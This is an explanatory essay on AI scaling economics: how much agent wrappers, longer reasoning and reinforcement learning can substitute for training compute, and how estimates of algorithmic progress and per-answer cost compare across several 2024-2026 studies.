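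The run records suggest an explanation: in the plain session, the model was already doing the searching that other wrappers impose. It built a general solution, spent hours trying changes to it and, near the end, turned to combining several solutions.

These results call for some caution because the contests are public and solutions may have been in the models' training data, although Brilliantov and colleagues checked for this. The researchers may also have tuned their own wrapper better than the others, and many of the intervals are wide. They consider "no worse than" better supported than any particular margin. The plain session wasn't always cheap, either. With GLM 5.2 it used about $12 of model time per run, against about $2 for AiScientist, because it kept resending a growing record. Renting the graphics processor for a day cost more than either.

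They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues as having found no significant improvement across 35 releases of "software-engineering harnesses". That makes the evidence sound broader than it is, because the study tested 35 successive releases of a single wrapper, Qwen Code, with one fixed model on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens but didn't fix measurably more bugs. This is decent evidence that months of revisions did little to improve one product, but it is weak evidence about the best possible wrapper.

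### Where wrappers still help

Small tests can also miss real differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points between two wrappers only about half the time. To account for this, they compared each change of wrapper with a rerun of the same wrapper. They tested seven models in three popular coding wrappers: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent.

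On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, changing the wrapper altered about 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same wrapper. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. The model mattered far more than the wrapper. In mini-SWE-agent, the weakest model fixed 13 to 15 of the 45 bugs and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 37.

Some combinations of model and wrapper did behave differently. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit a length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. So a wrapper can make a difference, but a ranking of wrappers based on one model may be wrong for another.

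How much a wrapper adds also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode with a simpler wrapper, mini-SWE-agent, across ten models. On bug repair, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. On ProgramBench, the agent receives a finished program that it can run and must write a new program that behaves the same way. There, by contrast, only the strongest models consistently benefited from a more complex wrapper, gaining 7 to 9 points from OpenCode or Claude Code.

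Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Proper file-editing tools raised the score by about 4 points. Helper agents with jobs specific to the task raised it by about 5, but general-purpose helpers lowered it. Shortening the record lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later. In one case, the plain agent probed the original program 133 times without learning much about its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, the agent made 43 better-chosen probes, and its copy passed 68%. However, the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have provided some of the same planning.

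*Elicitation or Expansion?* by Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of wrappers and scale. They had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite the wrapper around a much smaller model and keep the best version. With this wrapper, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. If the two models were trained on equal amounts of text, the wrapper helped at least as much as a fourfold increase in training compute.

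A question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* shows where the gain came from. The original wrapper used the question itself as its second search query and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The improved wrapper searched for the name that the first search had turned up, and it found the article 125 times.

On hard questions, however, the 8-billion-parameter model never overtook the larger one. Even after Kim and colleagues aimed the rewriting at hard questions, the smaller model solved 73% of them at least once in 128 attempts, while the larger model solved 78%. Similarly, on a criminal law test, the smaller model with its new wrapper was 16 points ahead of a larger one when each had a single attempt, but 4 points behind when each had 64. Much of the improvement came from the small model succeeding more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

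The small model's wrapper was also written by a far larger model, Opus 5, so this way of saving training compute, like distillation, mainly helps developers who are behind the leaders.

The strongest evidence for wrappers still comes from ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on it, then reached 99.95% with Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit used as a general-purpose wrapper. Hand-crafted wrappers have done worse on unfamiliar games. The Decoder reported that the older Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one in an environment the wrapper's designers knew, but 0% in an environment they didn't. According to ARC Prize, a prize-winning team in the 2026 contest found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model and that letting the model improvise worked better.

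Wrappers may help most when they supply something the model can't get any other way, which would explain why these gains are large and Brilliantov's are small. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning between moves helps enormously if the model would otherwise lose it, but a program that chooses which attempt to continue adds little when the model can already run code, read its own files and plan its next step.

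### Can a model learn what its wrapper does?

A wrapper's benefit disappears when someone uses the model without it, as *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out, and the best wrapper varies by task. Training the benefit into the model itself would be convenient. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests when that works.

They began with tiny models of about 680,000 parameters and two simple tasks. One was to write strings of 64 brackets in which every bracket closes properly, known as a Dyck language. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The researchers put each model in a wrapper that searched for a solution. One wrapper checked the model's steps and undid those that made success less likely. The other, for Sokoban, kept a queue of positions and explored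 the most promising one, considering only the model's two highest-rated moves.

They recorded these searches and trained a second model of the same size to reproduce them without the wrapper, but it failed. On Sokoban, the wrapper with the queue solved about 99% of ordinary puzzles, while the model trained on its records stayed close to the original model's much lower rate. Longer training helped only slightly, and twenty times as many records made hardly any difference.

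Larger models did better. The largest overtook the wrapper that took back steps. They still trailed the wrapper with the queue, though the gap shrank from 65 points to 13. Models of the same size could also learn a much simpler wrapper, at least on the kind of bracket strings they had trained on. This suggests that the small models lacked the capacity to carry out the search themselves. The comparison was slightly unfair, though, because the step-checking wrapper had an outside checker and the trained model did not.

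Gai and colleagues also proved that such a gap must exist for some problems. One example is deciding, given the one-way flights between N airports, whether any sequence of flights leads from one airport to another. Checking whether a single flight exists takes one table lookup. A wrapper can solve the whole problem by querying the model only about single flights. It lists every airport reachable in one flight, then in two, and so on, using at most N² queries.

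Answering in a single pass is harder. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however large the map. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can only solve problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. The flight problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, the problems a machine could solve with very little memory if it always guessed right. Complexity theorists widely believe that NL is not contained in TC0. If they are right, no amount of training can teach a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size to solve the flight problem for every map in a single pass.

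The proof also covers models that reason in writing before they answer, but only if the chain of thought is very short. Its length can grow only with the logarithm of the input's size. For a map of 1,000 airports, the table has a million entries and the logarithm is about 20, so the chain can be some fixed multiple of 20 tokens long. The proof needs this limit because chains this short are few enough for a circuit to check them all at once. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they could do the search in writing. In the paper's arithmetic experiment, a long enough chain of thought closed the gap.

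The theorem also shows little about what language models themselves can do, because in the flight example an ordinary search program does all the difficult computation and the model only looks up entries in a table. The proof shows that a wrapper can add something a single pass can't represent, but not that the wrappers people build do so.

### What 85 calls are worth

The same researchers tried a more realistic case, testing the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. It solved about 31% of the problems in a single attempt. Their largest wrapper arranged 85 calls to the model in a tree. The model wrote 64 separate solutions, merged them in groups of four into 16, then merged those into four and finally into one. This wrapper raised accuracy to 43.6%.

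A same-sized model trained on records of such runs leveled off near 36%. Training more of its parameters made little difference. Moving to a model with 4 billion parameters slightly more than closed the gap.

The usual formula for training compute turns this into a rough price for the wrapper. If both models train on the same amount of text, the larger one needs

4 / 1.7 ≈ 2.4 times the training compute.

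If the text grows in proportion to the model, as the Chinchilla results recommend, it needs

(4 / 1.7)² ≈ 5.5 times.

The lower figure is probably more realistic, because developers often train the small models of a family on the same very large body of text. If the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 85-call tree, both figures are somewhat high, since a slightly smaller model might have been enough to match the tree. But Gai and colleagues used a tree of only four calls for many of their variations, and the paper doesn't make clear which tree the larger model beat. If it was the four-call tree, the 85-call tree could be worth more than either figure.

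The wrapper takes a lot of compute to run. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. If replies are equally long, 85 calls to the smaller model therefore use about 85 × 1.7 / 4 ≈ 36 times as much inference compute as one call to the larger model. This estimate excludes the compute used to read earlier solutions before merging them.

Which option uses less compute depends on how many problems there are. Suppose both models are trained on 10 trillion tokens and each reply is 1,000 tokens long. The larger model then takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP more to train, and the wrapper takes about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP more per problem. The wrapper uses less compute in total until it has answered about half a billion problems. A laboratory that wants to demonstrate an ability once, or use it on a few thousand important questions, would therefore use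 far less compute with the wrapper. A popular chatbot would soon answer enough problems for the larger model to use less compute overall.

Results for QED-Nano, another model in the paper, suggest how much a wrapper can add when training is already very good. Its developers trained the 4-billion-parameter model intensively to write proofs. Their own wrapper raised its score on a set of Olympiad problems from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues put the same model in smaller trees of five to seven calls and found no clear gain. A tree of 40 calls did help, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens, over five times what the model can read at once, so nobody could train the model on it in one piece.

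### Do the two papers contradict each other?

Two papers seem to disagree about elaborate wrappers mostly because they mean different things by a model without a wrapper. On a quick reading, Brilliantov and colleagues show that such wrappers are useless, while Gai and colleagues show that they are irreplaceable.

Brilliantov's plain session is itself a wrapper by Gai's definition. It calls the model repeatedly for 24 hours, runs the model's code and lets it save files. The flight-map theorem doesn't apply to such a system, because the model can work through a long search and keep its notes on disk. Gai's models were far smaller and had to answer in one reply, with Qwen's extended reasoning turned off. Only one model in Brilliantov's study seemed to benefit from an elaborate wrapper. It was the weakest of those that were compared with published systems, as one would expect from Gai's experiments.

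The budgets also differ. Brilliantov gave every system the same number of hours, so a complicated search got no more time than a simple one, whereas Gai compared 85 calls with a single call.

Training can teach a model to direct a search itself instead of relying on a wrapper, provided the model still has the time and space to carry out the search. But if a model can't run code or see yesterday's files, a larger training run won't give it that access.

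In the invented example where AGI needs 100 times the compute of the largest run so far, a wrapper worth a factor of 2.4 would still leave AGI needing 42 times that run's compute, and one worth a factor of 5.5 would leave it needing 18 times. There is also little reason to expect a figure from a 1.7-billion-parameter model doing mathematics to hold for a frontier model across all tasks. The gain could well be smaller, since frontier models already run inside capable wrappers and their published scores include much of the benefit. A forecaster who extrapolates from those scores and then lowers the compute estimate further to account for wrappers would count part of that benefit twice.

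Another limitation is that neither paper tests jobs that take months, have vague goals or require lasting learning from experience. A Kaggle contest takes a day and comes with a score to aim for, and a competition problem has one correct answer. Outside memory and good checking might matter most on the longer, vaguer jobs. A more informative experiment would run models of increasing size on such jobs, each in a plain session and in the best available wrapper. If the wrapper's compute-equivalent gain rose with model size, that would suggest the hope of 2023 was premature rather than mistaken.

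## How much training can be replaced by letting a model think longer?

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first language model sold as a "reasoning model", meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Every leading developer has since adopted the method. It is the most recent paradigm change in language models to become standard practice, so it offers some evidence about how a new way of training affects the scale developers need.

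### How a model learns to reason at length

Earlier models could write out intermediate steps, but their reasoning often became incoherent and they seldom detected their mistakes. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduces both problems without anyone showing the model how to reason. The model writes, say, 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the ones whose final answers pass a check. Attempts in which the model tests a result or abandons a failing approach succeed more often, so training makes those behaviors more common.

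The attempts also get longer during training. DeepSeek R1's grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, according to the discussion in *How well does RL scale*, although DeepSeek wasn't trying to change their length.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training. Epoch fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value near 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

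If AGI needed 100 times the compute of the largest training run, a tenfold gain on all cognitive work would cut that to 10 times. But about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. The tenfold figure also leaves out the extra compute used to run the model, and extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

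### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute when a model answers is to lengthen its chain of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude method called budget forcing. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the program deletes the stop signal and adds "Wait", which often leads the model to continue exploring. If the model runs too long, the program cuts it off and makes it answer. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher as it used more tokens.

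Another way is to sample many separate attempts. If each has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, fifty independent attempts will include a right answer 92% of the time, but more attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Something also has to pick out the right answer. A program can do this for code with good tests, but other tasks need a vote among the attempts or a second model trained to grade them, and both methods can pick a wrong answer.

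*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, shows how much the benefit of extra runs depends on picking the best one. Combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra tripled token use but changed the score by at most half a point, while using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points. A higher reasoning setting didn't improve the score, but it increased token use by only 12%, so it barely tested the effect of longer thinking.

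### The first exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. He then varied the size of the tree from 1 position to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

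Jones had thought of search as needing much less compute than training, so it surprised him that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought search needed less because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson extended his experiment in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that the rate depended on how good the player already was. Among weak players, ten times more training was worth about 40 times more search. Near perfect play, 40 times more training replaced only about 13 times more search, and at perfect play there was nothing left to trade. They also studied pruning, repeated sampling and other techniques, and arrived at these rules of thumb for language models:

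| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

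They had observed the last of these rates only in programming problems and formal proofs. They thought combining techniques might save a factor of only 100 to 1,000 in total, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on language models, reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise its own solutions or to grade each step of a solution, so that a program could search for a good one. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered in one try, using 500 competition mathematics problems.

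To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute. The larger one costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. The smaller model can therefore use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, the multiplier is about 258 when R is 0.16, and only 16 when R is 22. A model that will see little use can afford to think far longer about each problem.

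On easy and medium problems, the small model usually won, at least when R was low. On the hardest ones, extra thinking helped it very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues conclude that training compute and thinking compute are not interchangeable one for one. Their comparison also somewhat favored the small model, because they gave the larger model no extra thinking time and didn't count the compute for the 2,048 samples per question they used to judge difficulty.

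### What the rate looks like now

Those experiments predate reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published test results for recent models, grouped by estimated training compute. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within the 2023 range.

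The rate may be better when measured in FLOP, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so each token takes less compute to produce. If parameters grew with the square root of training compute, as was optimal in the Chinchilla results, 14 times the tokens would take about 4.5 times the compute. However, the groups contain models that differ in age, data and design, and many of the training figures are guesses.

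OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison, because they came out together and the larger one took about nine times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every thinking budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in thinking. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. For every half-year of releases, Ruiloba Portilla found a point beyond which more tokens stopped helping, though on most tests that point has risen over time. His data don't cover repeated sampling.

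In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked what model a developer should train if it will get many attempts at each question. They used 106 small models, none with more than 901 million parameters. The best choice was much smaller than a conventionally proportioned model and trained on much more text. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, against 27.3% for the best conventionally proportioned model, which had 455 million. Both had the same training compute and the same inference compute, which was enough for about 27 guesses by the small model and about two by the larger one.

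This result changes how the training run is set up but not how large it is. A question also counts as solved if any guess is right, and without the answer key nobody could tell which of 27 guesses at the last word was correct.

### What reinforcement learning buys

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, argues in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a poor use of compute once the easy gains are gone. His main evidence is two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, that OpenAI published with o1. Scores rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning.

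The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten in compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord then assumes, based on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more inference. Matching one of the early jumps between GPT generations would then take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

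He also tried to separate the skill that reinforcement learning adds from the effect of writing more, by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model at equal numbers of tokens. At equal length, only 6 of the 34 points gained on hard mathematics problems remained, along with 9 of 24 on science questions and 4 of 49 on a mock AIME. Epoch AI had estimated that the two effects contributed about equally, but even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one.

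Ord argues that early reinforcement learning seemed efficient because it started from almost no compute. Increasing that compute tenfold might raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

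Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer reasoning but gives little weight to the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, a better form of reinforcement learning more than doubled it. The earlier models could not do some tasks at any length of reasoning, so longer reasoning could not replace training for those tasks. The reply adds that the cost of any given capability falls quickly after it first appears.

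Ord linked the poor slope to how little a model learns from each attempt, since a long answer may earn only a single mark of right or wrong. A reply in *How well does RL scale* argues that a constant inefficiency can't explain the slope. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, its curve would shift sideways and keep the same slope. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse during training.

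If answers grow longer in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. That alone would halve the slope. Ord agreed that this was a better fit. The commenter also expected better training data to help, and guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many.

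Ord's qualitative point is well supported, but his exponent is much shakier.

Ord also expected AI progress to slow, though he said this wasn't his main claim. Progress hasn't visibly slowed, judging by the past year's rise in Remote Labor Index scores. This rise doesn't refute his estimate, because developers were improving pretraining, data and inference at the same time.

### Does the method need a large base model?

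RLVR can only reinforce successes that happen. Suppose the program samples 16 attempts at each problem. If the base model succeeds on one attempt in ten, about 81% of problems yield at least one success. If it succeeds on one in ten thousand, only about one problem in 600 does, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

Forethought gives this as one reason to think that RLVR works badly or not at all below a certain scale. It also cites findings that small models don't learn the needed variety of behavior and that their performance levels off well below that of larger models. If so, RLVR is a scale-dependent improvement, and a developer who tried it on a 2019 model might have concluded that it was useless.

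It is less clear how large the base model has to be. QED-Nano, the proof-writing model with 4 billion parameters, does well on Olympiad problems, so the base model may only need to succeed sometimes, whatever its size. Easier starting problems or examples from a stronger model can raise the early success rate, although someone has to train the stronger model first.

Nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of RLVR changes with scale, and Forethought gives two reasons why this would be hard. First, RLVR comes after pretraining, data selection and an intermediate stage of training, each of which affects the result. Second, RLVR's main value is probably in skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure those.

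### When thinking longer stops being cheap

Suppose a large model takes T FLOP to train and a FLOP per answer. A smaller one matches it with a tenth of the training compute, but spends ten times as much on each answer. After n answers the totals are

large model: T + a·n

small model: T/10 + 10·a·n

The two are equal when n = T/(10a).

Suppose the large model takes 10^26 FLOP to train (T), has a trillion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP (a), so the break-even point is 5 billion answers. A chatbot with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in five days. For a few thousand research questions, the small model would need only about a tenth of the large model's total compute, including training.

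The comparison doesn't depend on model size if we count tokens instead. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token and writing takes about 2, so the totals are equal when the large model would have written 0.3 tokens for every token it trained on.

If the small model needed 25 times the compute per answer, break-even would come sooner, at about 1.9 billion answers. Training can delay break-even by making the model's reasoning shorter. In *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 8.08 million tokens on the test after training with thinking, compared with 19.85 million after training without it.

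An AI that did virtually all cognitive work would pass any of these break-even points very quickly, so its developer would have good reason to train a bigger model. For a first demonstration, though, a laboratory might well pay for longer thinking on a handful of important problems. By the 2023 rules of thumb, closing a hundredfold gap in training compute this way would multiply the cost of each answer by 100 to 1,000. The approach works only if today's models already sometimes succeed at the necessary tasks and someone can recognize the successes.

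### Where the saved compute went

At first the new method shrank the largest training runs. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It also predicted that GPT-6 would probably reverse the drop, and GPT-6 Astra now has the largest estimated training compute of any model.

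Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Reasoning gave developers another way to use more compute, but it also lowered the scale needed to reach many fixed targets. Developers could have stopped at o1's abilities and kept the roughly tenfold saving in training, but they chose to build more capable models. If AGI is a fixed target and much of the remaining work resembles mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has already lowered the scale AGI requires, however much the laboratories now spend. The measurements give much less reason to think it has lowered the requirement for work that nobody can check easily.

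## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability fallen?

Estimates of the yearly fall run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Much of that spread arises because some researchers count training FLOP, others count the price of an answer, and some include savings that depend on someone having already trained a larger model.

### Training compute for a fixed level of performance

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which became the standard reference. They collected 231 language models released from 2012 onward and recorded each one's size, training data, date and perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with the loss). They then fitted formulas that separate the effect of scale from the effect of the date. The effect of the date is the algorithmic progress, meaning how much less compute a later model needs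 for the same perplexity. They found that the compute halves about every 8 months, so

yearly factor = 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Newer models were usually also bigger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured trend comes from growing scale. The main formula also treats all developers as having equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this could make the estimate up to nine times too fast. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Ho calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and uses updated data to give a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

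Perplexity also misses most of what post-training adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used test scores. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the formula can compare two models that never took the same one.

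The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k·log₁₀(F) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it can change the estimate a lot. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the compute needed falls 10-fold when k is 0.3 and 32-fold when k is 0.2. The researchers estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. Their central result was a 6-fold fall per year, with a range of 2 to 50, and another way of fitting the same data gave 20.

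Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability was falling "maybe ~4x/year" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He was talking about money as much as FLOP. In his example, a twofold "compute multiplier" makes it possible to reach a given coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He said his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year had left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it, so his fourfold figure probably includes some of both. He has seen data that outsiders haven't, but he gave no calculation.

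### Catching up with a capability somebody has already reached

The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher picked a score on an index that averages ten tests, found the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and drew a line through those models. He repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold fall in compute per year, and the median gives a 16-fold fall.

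The individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which reduces confidence in the result. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but training obviously hadn't become ten times more efficient in that week. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both known for brute-force training, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection.

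Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. His critic still thought the method unreliable but forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the same index over the following year, so they disagreed more about the method than the number.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and beat it comfortably. At that rate, the training compute needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers and writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run, so extra inference compute offsets some of the training compute it saved.

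Two other things inflate catch-up rates. Developers increasingly train with the popular tests in mind, and test questions leak into training data.

### The price of an answer

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates that cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on the test by their price. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on contest mathematics.

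To isolate the technical part, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance got 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, and

4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

This is the source of the often-quoted "3-fold a year" for inference. Its closeness to Epoch AI's 2.8 is a coincidence, since Epoch AI's figure is for training models and this one is for using them. The 3-fold figure depends on picking the best-value models. Across all open-weight models in the sample, *The Price of Progress* finds no saving on the science questions after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

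Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on graduate-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, which is over 80-fold a year and much faster than the average.

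The rate also depends on how new the capability is. The price of a given level of capability falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from using less compute. A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, which also holds prices down.

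*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall, based on 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of e^0.73 ≈ 2.1. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate probably differs from Epoch AI's partly because Zhu tracks posted prices across the market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu dropped those with signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimate.

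| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | What else can move the number |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining for a fixed prediction error | 2.8 | Growing scale |
| Training for a fixed ability at a leading developer (Amodei's guess) | About 4 | Better use of hardware |
| Training to match a score another model has reached | 16 to 60 | Distillation, longer reasoning, training aimed at the tests |
| Running an open-weight model at a fixed score, after removing hardware | About 3 | Looking only at the best-value models |
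| Buying a fixed benchmark score | 13 | Cheaper chips, shrinking margins |

These figures can't be averaged or checked against one another. Suppose a developer replaces a model with an equally good one that is half the size and trained on twice as much text. Training compute stays the same, but generating each token takes half as much compute. The last two rows would show a twofold improvement, while the first three would show none.

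### What actually improved?

Byrnes tried to work out where the gains came from. He says he has no experience training language models, and he revised his essay heavily after readers corrected it, so the comments are nearly as useful as the essay. He sorts the progress into five categories.

The core learning algorithm includes the architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Switching to the transformer brought a very large gain, and the Chinchilla result corrected a wasteful division of compute between parameters and text. Beyond those two, Byrnes attributes about a tenfold gain since 2018 to this category, or roughly 30% a year. He estimates a factor of 2 or 3 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 from five smaller changes combined, and perhaps 2 from more recent tricks.

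Separately, language models have become better at handling long contexts. Early transformers ran short of memory on long texts, and newer forms of attention store less for each token. Byrnes thinks this improvement was very important but can't quantify it.

Other gains come from tuning code for particular hardware. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a graphics chip, tripled the speed of some training setups. These gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Engineers also have to redo much of the work whenever the chips change or the cluster grows.

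Data improvements include using expert-written material, filtering, and training on text from other models, as in distillation. Byrnes believes distillation explains most of the 3-fold yearly fall in the cost of running a model, because each time the largest models improve, developers can use them to train better small ones.

His last category covers changes he doesn't consider efficiency at all, such as reasoning, learning from human feedback, tools and the ability to handle images.

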